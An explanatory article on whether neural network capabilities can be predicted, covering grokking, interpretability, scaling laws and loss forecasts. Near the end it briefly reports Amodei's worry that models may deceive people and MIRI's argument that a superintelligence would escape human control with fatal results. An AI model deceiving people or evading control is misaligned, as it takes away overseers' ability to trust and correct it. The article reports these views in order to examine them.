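# Predictability of capabilities in learned neural systems

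## How a neural network acquires abilities nobody wrote down

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into an output through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and these and a few other adjustable numbers are its parameters. A programmer writes the steps that ordinary software follows, whereas a neural network's steps are determined by its parameters, which are set by an automatic procedure called training. The network's capabilities (what it can do on a class of tasks under good conditions, whether or not it does so by default) therefore result from training, and engineers often discover them by testing the finished system. People disagree about how much anyone could know before testing, and the answer depends on how training works.

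### Training, one weight at a time

Training requires a measure of error called the loss, a single number that falls as the network's outputs come closer to the data. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and predict text in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of one. At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the surprise at that position is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The loss is the average surprise over all positions.

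Take a toy model with one weight, w, whose only job is to say whether "the kettle is" continues with "hot" or "cold". It gives "hot" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 the two words are equally likely. Suppose the training text has "hot". The loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is p − 1 = −0.5, and the minus sign means that a larger w would lower the loss. Gradient descent takes a small step downhill:

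new w = old w − learning rate × slope = 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05

The probability of "hot" rises from 0.5 to about 0.512 and the loss falls to about 0.668. A text with "cold" would move the weight the other way. If nine texts in ten have "hot", the updates balance near w = 2.2, where the model gives "hot" a probability of 90 percent. The data and the update rule determine this value, which nobody typed in.

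Training a real model applies the same rule to all its parameters at once, using the gradient, the list of all the slopes. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released openly in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Developers train language models in stages. The first and broadest is pretraining, in which the model usually learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training covers all later stages, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. Every stage adjusts the model's weights in small steps, but the data and the training objective differ between stages.

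### What designers specify and what they leave open

Designers choose the architecture, the data, the objective and the optimiser. The architecture is the layout of the multiplications and additions. Most language models use the transformer, in which "attention" components let the computation at one token draw on other tokens. The objective is the loss or reward, and the optimiser is the exact rule that turns slopes into updates.

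Developers do not choose the procedure a trained network uses to lower the loss. Any setting of the weights that lowers it counts as progress, whatever method those weights implement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its models arrive at their own strategies during training, and that the developers cannot simply look those strategies up.

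The parts of a network that designers specify constrain what it learns, so the division between the two is not strict. Designers can therefore make a procedure easier or harder to learn without writing it. One example in the survey is induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. One-layer models do not normally develop this ability, but they did when Olsson and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture so that a single layer could hold the whole mechanism.

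### A network that learned to add on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a case small enough to follow from beginning to end. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112, where counting past 112 leads back to 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, they used 30 percent for training and the rest for testing. Each number entered the network as a symbol without digits, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. The optimiser made 40,000 passes (epochs) over the training sums and applied weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero.

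The network soon got every training sum right by memorising the answers, but it still did badly on sums it had not seen. After around 10,000 epochs, with the same data and settings, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had discovered and named this delay in *Grokking*. In their most extreme example, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It fitted the training half in under 1,000 steps, generalised very little before 100,000, and came close to perfect on the other half only near one million. The delay grew as the training data shrank. On one task, when the networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing a further one percent lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 percent. On one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even with 95 percent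 of the table. They had memorised their training data as well as the successful networks had, so training accuracy alone could not distinguish the two outcomes.

Nanda and colleagues analyzed the adding network's weights and found that it had learned to add using trigonometry. For a whole number k, let θ = 2πk/113. The computation runs as follows.

1. The input layer turns a into cos θa and sin θa, which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
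2. The middle layers multiply these values to obtain the angle of the sum: cos θ(a+b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb, and sin θ(a+b) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer turns the circle back by c: cos θ(a+b−c) = cos θ(a+b) cos θc + sin θ(a+b) sin θc.
4. The output layer adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the candidate with the highest total is the answer.

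The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which is when c is correct. Wrapping around needs no separate step, since 150 and 37 are the same point on the circle. Several circles are useful because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. When all five circles are summed with equal weight, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, and the correct answer scores 5.

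Several results support this reading. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70 percent. When the team removed only the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

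Once the team understood the algorithm, they could trace its development through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the outputs, so it tracks how good the circle method has become. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it tracks how much the memorised table still contributes. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised. From 1,400 to 9,400 the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the circle method took over. Performance on unseen sums jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised table, so the sudden change in behaviour came at the end of a gradual change inside the network.

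These measures are of limited use for forecasting because both require the five frequencies, which the researchers knew only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. Researchers have also found mechanisms in language models that form before the matching behaviour. For instance, attention patterns that track syntax appear before scores on a grammar test improve. But Barez and colleagues judge nearly all such early-warning evidence to be retrospective, and they add that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

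The delay also depends heavily on training conditions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it on arithmetic-like tasks where it normally appears. The adding network did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, so the role of weight decay is less clear than the adding network suggests.

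Theory has nevertheless predicted some effects before they were observed. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, in which weight decay favours whichever achieves its results with smaller weights. The paper used this account to predict two effects and then confirmed them. In the first, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising. In the second, a network generalises late and only partially.

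The example suggests that a network's method can be hard to predict before training but possible to read afterwards. Nobody chose the trigonometry. A programmer would have added the two numbers and taken the remainder, and someone who knew the architecture, data, objective and optimiser in full would have had little reason to expect five circles. Training can also find other methods. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) calls this one "clock" and describes it alongside "pizza", which Zhong and colleagues (2023) discovered in similar networks and which adds the two points on the circle as vectors instead of adding their angles. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues also found that one network can hold several methods in parallel. Once training had finished, however, researchers could read the procedure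 from the network precisely enough to check their reading by deletion.

### How far the reading reaches in large models

Nobody has explained a large language model this completely. The best results cover single behaviours, such as arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that three language models add ordinary numbers with a relative of the clock method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary base-10 addition, using 28 neurons in one layer, and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the internal state from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer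 "February". Copying in the other direction produced "14". Someone who knew that small networks use circular arithmetic for circular sums would reasonably have expected the larger model to do the same with months, which run in a circle.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes this shared circuit as a reason to trust the model on additions it has not seen before. That reason applies more to the sum the model computes internally than to its final answer. Llama correctly answered 82 percent of month questions with steps of up to a year. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the correct sum was present inside the model in 63 percent of the researchers' interventions, and the error arose when the model converted the sum back to a month.

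Another approach is to train networks that are easier to interpret. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. The circuits for simple programming tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit decided how to close a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Because this average weakens as the text grows, the researchers expected the model to fail on long lists. It did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had predicted behaviour from a model's internals, but the model was tiny, the task was chosen for its simplicity, and each circuit took about one researcher-day of work. Sparse models are also very inefficient to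 train, and Gao and colleagues think them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights have an explanation in sparse networks, but that this is not true of ordinary ones.

Researchers study commercial models through a substitute. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of a model with more readable components trained to imitate them, then traced how the substitute reached its output on a given prompt. The method's developers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A substitute can also reach the right output by a different route from the original. Training the readable components for a model of nine billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours, and Barez and colleagues regard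 doing this for the largest models as intractable for now. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

Even careful readings of small networks sometimes need correction. According to the survey, one team explained how networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. A second team found that explanation incomplete, and a third found both teams' explanations incomplete. As of 2026, researchers can explain selected behaviours by reading a network after training, but they cannot yet list everything a large model can do.

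### Five things one might want to predict

A forecast can be right about one property of a network and wrong about another. Five properties come up repeatedly.

1. The loss is the number that training reduces. For large language models it is the easiest of the five to forecast, by means of scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate it to model size, data and computing power.
2. An average score summarises results over many downstream tasks, meaning tasks on which people test a model, as distinct from the objective it was trained on. Gains on some tasks can hide failures on others.
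3. A named skill is success at one specified task, such as adding modulo 113. Skills can change abruptly while the average moves smoothly, which is the origin of the debate over "emergent abilities".
4. The date of a skill is the training step, model size or calendar time at which it appears. Someone who had correctly foreseen that Power and colleagues' network would learn division could still have been wrong about the timing by a factor of a thousand.
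5. Behaviour in new situations is what the system does with inputs unlike those in its tests. The list-closing model looked competent on short lists, and its mistakes on long ones became foreseeable only after the researchers had read its circuit.

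## The view that capabilities follow laws of scale

Of the five properties, the case for prediction is strongest for the loss and the average score. Supporters of this view accept that nobody chooses the procedures inside a network, but they argue that a forecaster doesn't need to know them. The loss of a large training run tends to lie on a smooth curve, and developers can plot the early part of that curve from cheaper runs. They use such curves to decide how big the next model should be and how much text to train it on before they pay for the run.

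### Two laws and a worked example

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes on different amounts of text. The loss fell as a power law in model size and in the amount of text, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the input multiplies the output by the same factor. The exponent for the number of parameters was 0.076, so when text was plentiful, ten times the parameters multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, whether the starting point was a million parameters or a billion. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered much less than its size.

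The law also affected how developers spent their budgets. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a common estimate for a transformer is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. On a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and disagreed. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Their formula for the loss became the standard one:

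L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and text. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable: more than one word can follow "the kettle is".
- A and α set how much loss a limited number of parameters adds, and how quickly that amount shrinks as N grows.
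- B and β do the same for a limited amount of text.

Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to finished runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives:

1. Parameter term: 406.4 / (70 × 10^9)^0.34 ≈ 406.4 / 4,868 ≈ 0.083
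2. Data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 0.163
3. Loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the first term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34 ≈ 2.19 and the second by 10^0.28 ≈ 1.91. The loss is then 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81. This run uses about a hundred times the compute and halves the part of the loss above E. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14.4 to 16.3 percent.

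The formula also explains why Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used a similar amount of compute, did worse than Chinchilla despite having four times as many parameters. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99.

The constant E, a floor that Kaplan and colleagues' formulas lacked, has a large effect on forecasts. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) measures this effect on Pythia, a public family of language models. A power law without a floor, fitted to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding the floor cut the average prediction error on a word-prediction test from 22 percent to 6 percent for models trained on one version of the data, and to 10 percent for models trained on another.

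Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) disputed the published constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the data points from one of Hoffmann's figures, judged that the original fit matched them poorly, and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. These values give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, which is 0.04 higher than under the original fit. For a run with ten times the parameters and training tokens, and so a hundred times the compute, they give 1.89, which is 0.07 higher.

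A second dispute is about how to divide a compute budget. One of Hoffmann's methods trains models of different sizes with equal compute, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the size at its lowest point as the best. Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that this method is biased even on noise-free artificial data. Applied to published data from Meta's Llama 3, it would make the model too small, an error they estimate at 6.5 percent of a 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP budget.

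According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the original conflict between Kaplan and Hoffmann to differences in method. The two teams counted parameters differently, raised the learning rate differently at the start of training, and differed in how they tuned models of different sizes. Both teams found smooth curves, but developers who followed Kaplan's earlier advice trained models on too little text for their size.

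### Forecasts made before the run ended

Forecasts made in advance are better evidence than curves fitted to finished runs, since those curves may have been chosen to match known results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts, one of them for GPT-4's final loss. Researchers fitted a power law with a floor to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's run began, without using any of its results, and it closely matched the final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

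The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems graded by running the model's answers. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The report shows a close match for the third-easiest group and says the predictions for the other groups were nearly as accurate, except for the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training data or training compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat either fit.

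The same report includes a task on which the trend from smaller models predicted a change in the wrong direction. Each question in Hindsight Neglect describes a bet, and the model must decide whether the person was right to take it. The correct answer depends on the odds, but the outcome suggests the opposite answer, as when someone takes a bad bet and wins. Before GPT-4, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they based their answers on the outcome, but GPT-4 got essentially every question right. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline on this skill, even though the forecast of GPT-4's loss was accurate.

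Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has given outsiders more to check. Its Delphi suite comes with the article *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*, by Held and the Marin community (2026). The team trained models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets, which shows how best to split each budget between model size and training data. The runs deliberately include bad splits. For example, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 7 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter, while the largest run in the suite used about 25.

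Before that largest run, Marin registered a forecast of its final loss. The run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 628 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss and was fitted to runs using 300 times less compute. That factor compares the largest run with the largest compute budget in the fit, 3 × 10^20 FLOP, not with the combined compute of all the smaller runs. Marin has released the models, the recipe and the data behind its plots.

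Smooth scaling also occurs outside text. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a law for models that learn from particle-physics data. The researchers fitted it to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP and then trained five more models with as much as 113 times that compute. The forecasts of the loss were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at worst.

A larger Marin run has so far been harder to forecast. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and Marin's official law for its loss extrapolates from four smaller runs. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compares that law with TabPFN, a general-purpose statistical predictor for tables of numbers. Over 14 checkpoints, the last about 15 percent of the way through training, the official law missed the loss by 0.058 on average. That error is about half the reduction in loss from a hundredfold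 increase in compute in the Chinchilla calculation, although the two losses were measured on different texts. TabPFN missed by 0.079 when it used only the smaller runs, and by 0.022 when it also had five early readings from the large run. The early readings therefore reduced the error more than a better method of extrapolating from small models did. The comparison does not test the forecast of the final loss.

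### What the loss tells us about abilities

Forecasting the loss helps predict capabilities only if loss and capabilities are connected. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. Lourie and colleagues checked this on two versions of the transformer that normalise their internal signals at different points. When they plotted accuracy on several easy downstream tasks against pretraining loss, both versions fell on the same line.

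This supports a strong form of the view. If the loss determines what a model can do, and the loss is predictable, then the general level of capability is also predictable, whatever circuits the network has learned. There is some direct evidence for this in average scores. Li and Liu used records from smaller models to predict the average accuracy of models with 750 million to one billion parameters on ten tasks. Their predictions were off by 1.6 percentage points on average and were too low for the best models.

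The correspondence implies only that two models with the same loss would have similar capabilities. It can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached. Converting a predicted loss into an accuracy also adds error, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that such forecasts are very sensitive to small errors in the predicted text loss. Supporters reply that the scoring causes part of the problem, because accuracy can stay near chance while the probability of the right answer improves smoothly.

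### Where power laws might come from

There is no general proof that a trained network must follow a power law, but researchers have plausible explanations. One is based on how data varies. Images and texts vary in many directions, with a few accounting for most of the variation and a long tail accounting for the rest. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, reports in a summary of theoretical work that the variation along the k-th direction falls as a power of k, that the network's nonlinear features extend this pattern to more directions, and that the loss on new data then follows a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

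If the variation along the k-th direction is proportional to 1/k², a model that has captured the first ten directions misses about 5.8 percent of the total variation. With a hundred directions it misses about 0.6 percent, and with a thousand about 0.06 percent. Each tenfold increase in capacity removes roughly nine tenths of the remaining error, so the error follows a power law. In this theory it is best to increase data and parameters in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found by experiment.

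Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply similar arithmetic to skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network learns many separate skills, each abruptly and the most useful first, and that the usefulness of the k-th skill falls as a power of k. The loss would then fall smoothly because it averages over many skills. If this is right, the sudden improvement of the network that learned to add modulo 113 is compatible with a smooth loss curve for a large language model. A forecaster could predict how much the next tenfold increase in compute will lower the loss without knowing which skills will produce the gain.

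Explanations based on fixed features leave out much of what neural networks do, because a network also changes its features to suit the task during training, as the adding network did when it learned to represent numbers as points on circles. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed a simplified model of this process. Feature learning nearly doubled the exponent for improvement with training time on hard tasks and left it unchanged on easy ones. The exponent therefore depends on how the network learns as well as on the data, and researchers still have to measure it for a real language model.

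### One recipe and fixed data

All these forecasts assume that the large run differs from the small ones only in scale. Bryant and Liu (2026) write in *Practical Scaling Laws* that a fit is conditional on one architecture family, one distribution of training data and one training recipe, which includes the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the batch size. The fitted constants depend on these choices, so a developer who changes the optimiser or the mix of texts needs new small runs before trusting the curve.

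Li and Liu measured how much the data matter by predicting the loss curves of larger models from smaller ones across 25 data recipes. When they removed the label that identified the recipe, the error on the larger models rose nearly eightfold, from 0.013 to 0.103. Every recipe in the test had also appeared among the smaller runs, so even the result with labels does not extend to new kinds of data.

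Hoffmann's formula also assumes that each training token is new. If a developer runs out of text and repeats it, D could mean the number of different tokens or the number the model has processed, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. It also cannot represent overfitting, in which a large model memorises a small dataset and does worse on new text. The formula fails for very small models and datasets too. For one parameter and one token it gives a loss of about 819, whereas a model that guesses evenly among 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of only 10.4.

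Bryant and Liu propose a replacement:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss from uninformed guessing, T is the number of examples the model processes, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The three terms of h represent too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. The lower-case letters and exponents are fitted constants. When h is very large, the loss approaches L₀, and when h is small and no data repeat, the formula behaves much like Hoffmann's. Bryant and Liu compared it with five other formulas on nine sets of runs, holding back either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. The formula covers a wider range of conditions than earlier laws, but they still fit it separately to each recipe.

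### Tuning can hide the law

Poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training, can hide a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models of up to 268 million. At each scale they tried random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best results. With 4 combinations per scale, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. The team obtained an accurate law only with 256.

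The reason is that small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A hurried search therefore worsens the measured results of small models more than those of large ones, which gives the fitted curve the wrong slope. By comparison, the choice of which parameters to count made little difference in these experiments.

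Lourie and colleagues think this explains why earlier surveys found scaling laws from small models unreliable. Their remedy takes relatively little compute, because compute grows with the square of model size when parameters and data grow together. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Marin also tuned heavily for Delphi, sweeping seven optimiser settings in 3,737 runs.

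### How far a curve can reach

Long extrapolations remain uncertain even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples, each with 128 runs at four model sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimates of the floor, E, varied widely. The small runs were all far above the floor, so they provided little information about its value. Comparisons between architectures have the same weakness, because at a large enough scale the architecture with the lower estimate of E is predicted to perform better.

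In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula in the usual way to four published sets of runs, including Delphi's. They then searched for other values of the formula's five constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

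Such a range is compatible with forecasts that miss the loss by less than one percent, because the curve is so flat at large scale. In the Chinchilla calculation, lowering the loss from 1.81 to 1.80 takes about 1.8 times the compute. A small error in the predicted loss therefore produces a large error in the predicted compute needed to reach it, and in the date when a developer could afford that compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei used the general formula rather than Marin's own procedure, so their range is not a margin of error for the Delphi forecast. Their result still means that a developer planning a run far beyond the data should report the range of curves that fit, since the one a standard program returns can depend on where its search started.

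## The view that unspecified learning makes capabilities unpredictable

People who hold this view mostly accept the scaling laws, but they argue that a developer can predict a model's final loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes a paradox in which loss improves predictably with scale, and average performance loosely follows it, but nobody can predict which specific skills a larger model will have.

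### From low loss to unknown skills

The argument runs as follows.

1. Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.
2. Many different internal procedures would lower it by about the same amount.
3. Designers choose the data, architecture, objective and optimiser, but they do not choose among these procedures.
4. Whether a model can do a given task depends on which procedures it has learned.
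5. A forecast of the loss therefore does not say which abilities a model will have, or at what size they will appear.

Networks that learn modular addition illustrate step 2, since some use the clock method and others use the pizza method. *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025) describes a more distant case, networks of molecules that bind in pairs and learn to classify chemical mixtures. The researchers trained them with an evolutionary procedure and with gradient descent. Performance was comparable, but each run produced a different network.

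Ganguli and colleagues base step 5 on the idea that a single task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance barely changes. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a model spreads its probability evenly over a thousand possible answers. Its loss on each answer is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If a larger model gets every sum right, the average loss falls by 6.9 / 1,000,000, or about 0.000007. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi run was within 0.2 percent, which is an error of 0.004 on a loss of 2. That error is more than 500 times the contribution of three-digit addition, so even with an excellent forecast of the loss, we could not tell whether the model will be able to add.

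GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020, improved abruptly at three-digit addition as model size increased. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30 percent, and the full model, with 280 billion, reached 60 percent.

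### Limited foresight and lost control

The four best-known statements of this view differ in how much they claim. Ganguli and colleagues claim only that developers have limited foresight. They expect larger models to do better on most tasks, but they don't think developers can tell which tasks will improve sharply, or whether these will include harmful ones. Testing the finished model only partly helps, because the model accepts any text as input and a skill can stay unknown until someone asks for it. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 solely to run a fantasy role-playing game, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic they liked.

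*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box". The buyer can be confident of getting something valuable but can't say what it will be. The paper's main examples are few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a handful of examples in its input, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it works through a hard problem in writing. Researchers apparently discovered GPT-3's few-shot learning on practical tasks only after training the model, and its chain-of-thought reasoning several months after the model's broad public release.

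Bowman also describes a forecasting contest from the summer of 2021. Professional forecasters, with access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best language-model scores on two tasks for each of the next four years. By the summer of 2022, the actual scores had already passed the consensus forecast for 2024. The organizers had told the forecasters which skills to consider, so the forecasters' error was about when models would reach those scores.

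A related idea is that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a saying Amodei credits to his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, which determine roughly where a plant grows but not its exact shape. Amodei is mainly concerned with behaviour. He argues that developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't meaningfully predict whether it will deceive people, and so struggle to rule it out.

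"Put a tomato seed into the ground and you get a tomato plant," the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), before asking how on earth the plant works. He was describing how little researchers understand language models, but his example also shows that people can predict what will grow without knowing how, if they have grown it before. The developer of a model larger than any earlier one has no experience with a model of that size.

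Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Lawfare quotes them as saying that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their reason, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people would lose control of such a system by default. They call AI systems "grown, not crafted", a contrast that MIRI (2024) had already drawn in a briefing on extinction risk.

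MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that nobody can now predict the specifics of what a superintelligence would do, but it confidently predicts a terrible outcome because most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. Ganguli and Bowman are unsure which abilities will arrive, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume very great ability and predict what a system that has it would do. The unpredictability of individual skills supports their conclusion only with a further premise about goals.

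### From "not specified" to "not predictable"

All these versions depend on the assumption that nobody can predict what designers leave unspecified. Havlík (2025) defends this assumption in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* by comparing neural networks to cellular automata, grids of cells that each change state according to a simple rule about their neighbours. For some automata, the only way to find the state after a given number of steps is to run every step. The philosopher Mark Bedau called this "underivability except by simulation". Havlík suggests that the same may be true of neural networks, in which case the only way to learn a model's abilities would be to train it. He also cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single starting weight by about 10^(−10) can have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights again.

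This is good evidence that the final weights are unpredictable, but weaker evidence that abilities are. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reviews research in which networks with different random starting weights formed similar internal representations. Forecasters also don't have to derive an ability from the activity of single neurons. Marin replaced the full simulation with much smaller runs, and this worked for predicting the loss. Experiments are needed to find out whether small runs are as informative about a specific skill, and a proof that no derivation exists would not settle that question.

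A gas shows that the inference fails as a general rule. Nobody specifies the motion of each molecule, or could follow it, but the pressure obeys the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure. The pressure is steady because it comes from an enormous number of small molecular impacts. Random variation in an average of N independent contributions shrinks as 1/√N, and a litre of air holds roughly 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, so the variation is less than one part in a hundred billion.

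*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same principle to networks, keeping large-scale features and leaving out microscopic detail. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory of this type, which they call learning mechanics. They compare today's scaling laws to Boyle's law for gases, which people discovered by measurement long before anyone could explain it.

The gas comparison supports forecasts of the loss. It supports forecasts of the average score less securely, because that score sums over far fewer and less similar parts. It does not support forecasts of whether or when a particular skill will appear. Simon and colleagues caution that most large-scale statistics of networks follow no simple general law. The ideal gas law also leaves out abrupt changes, such as steam condensing into water, and does not give the temperature at which they happen. Ganguli and colleagues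 make a similar point about weather, noting that seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a single day.

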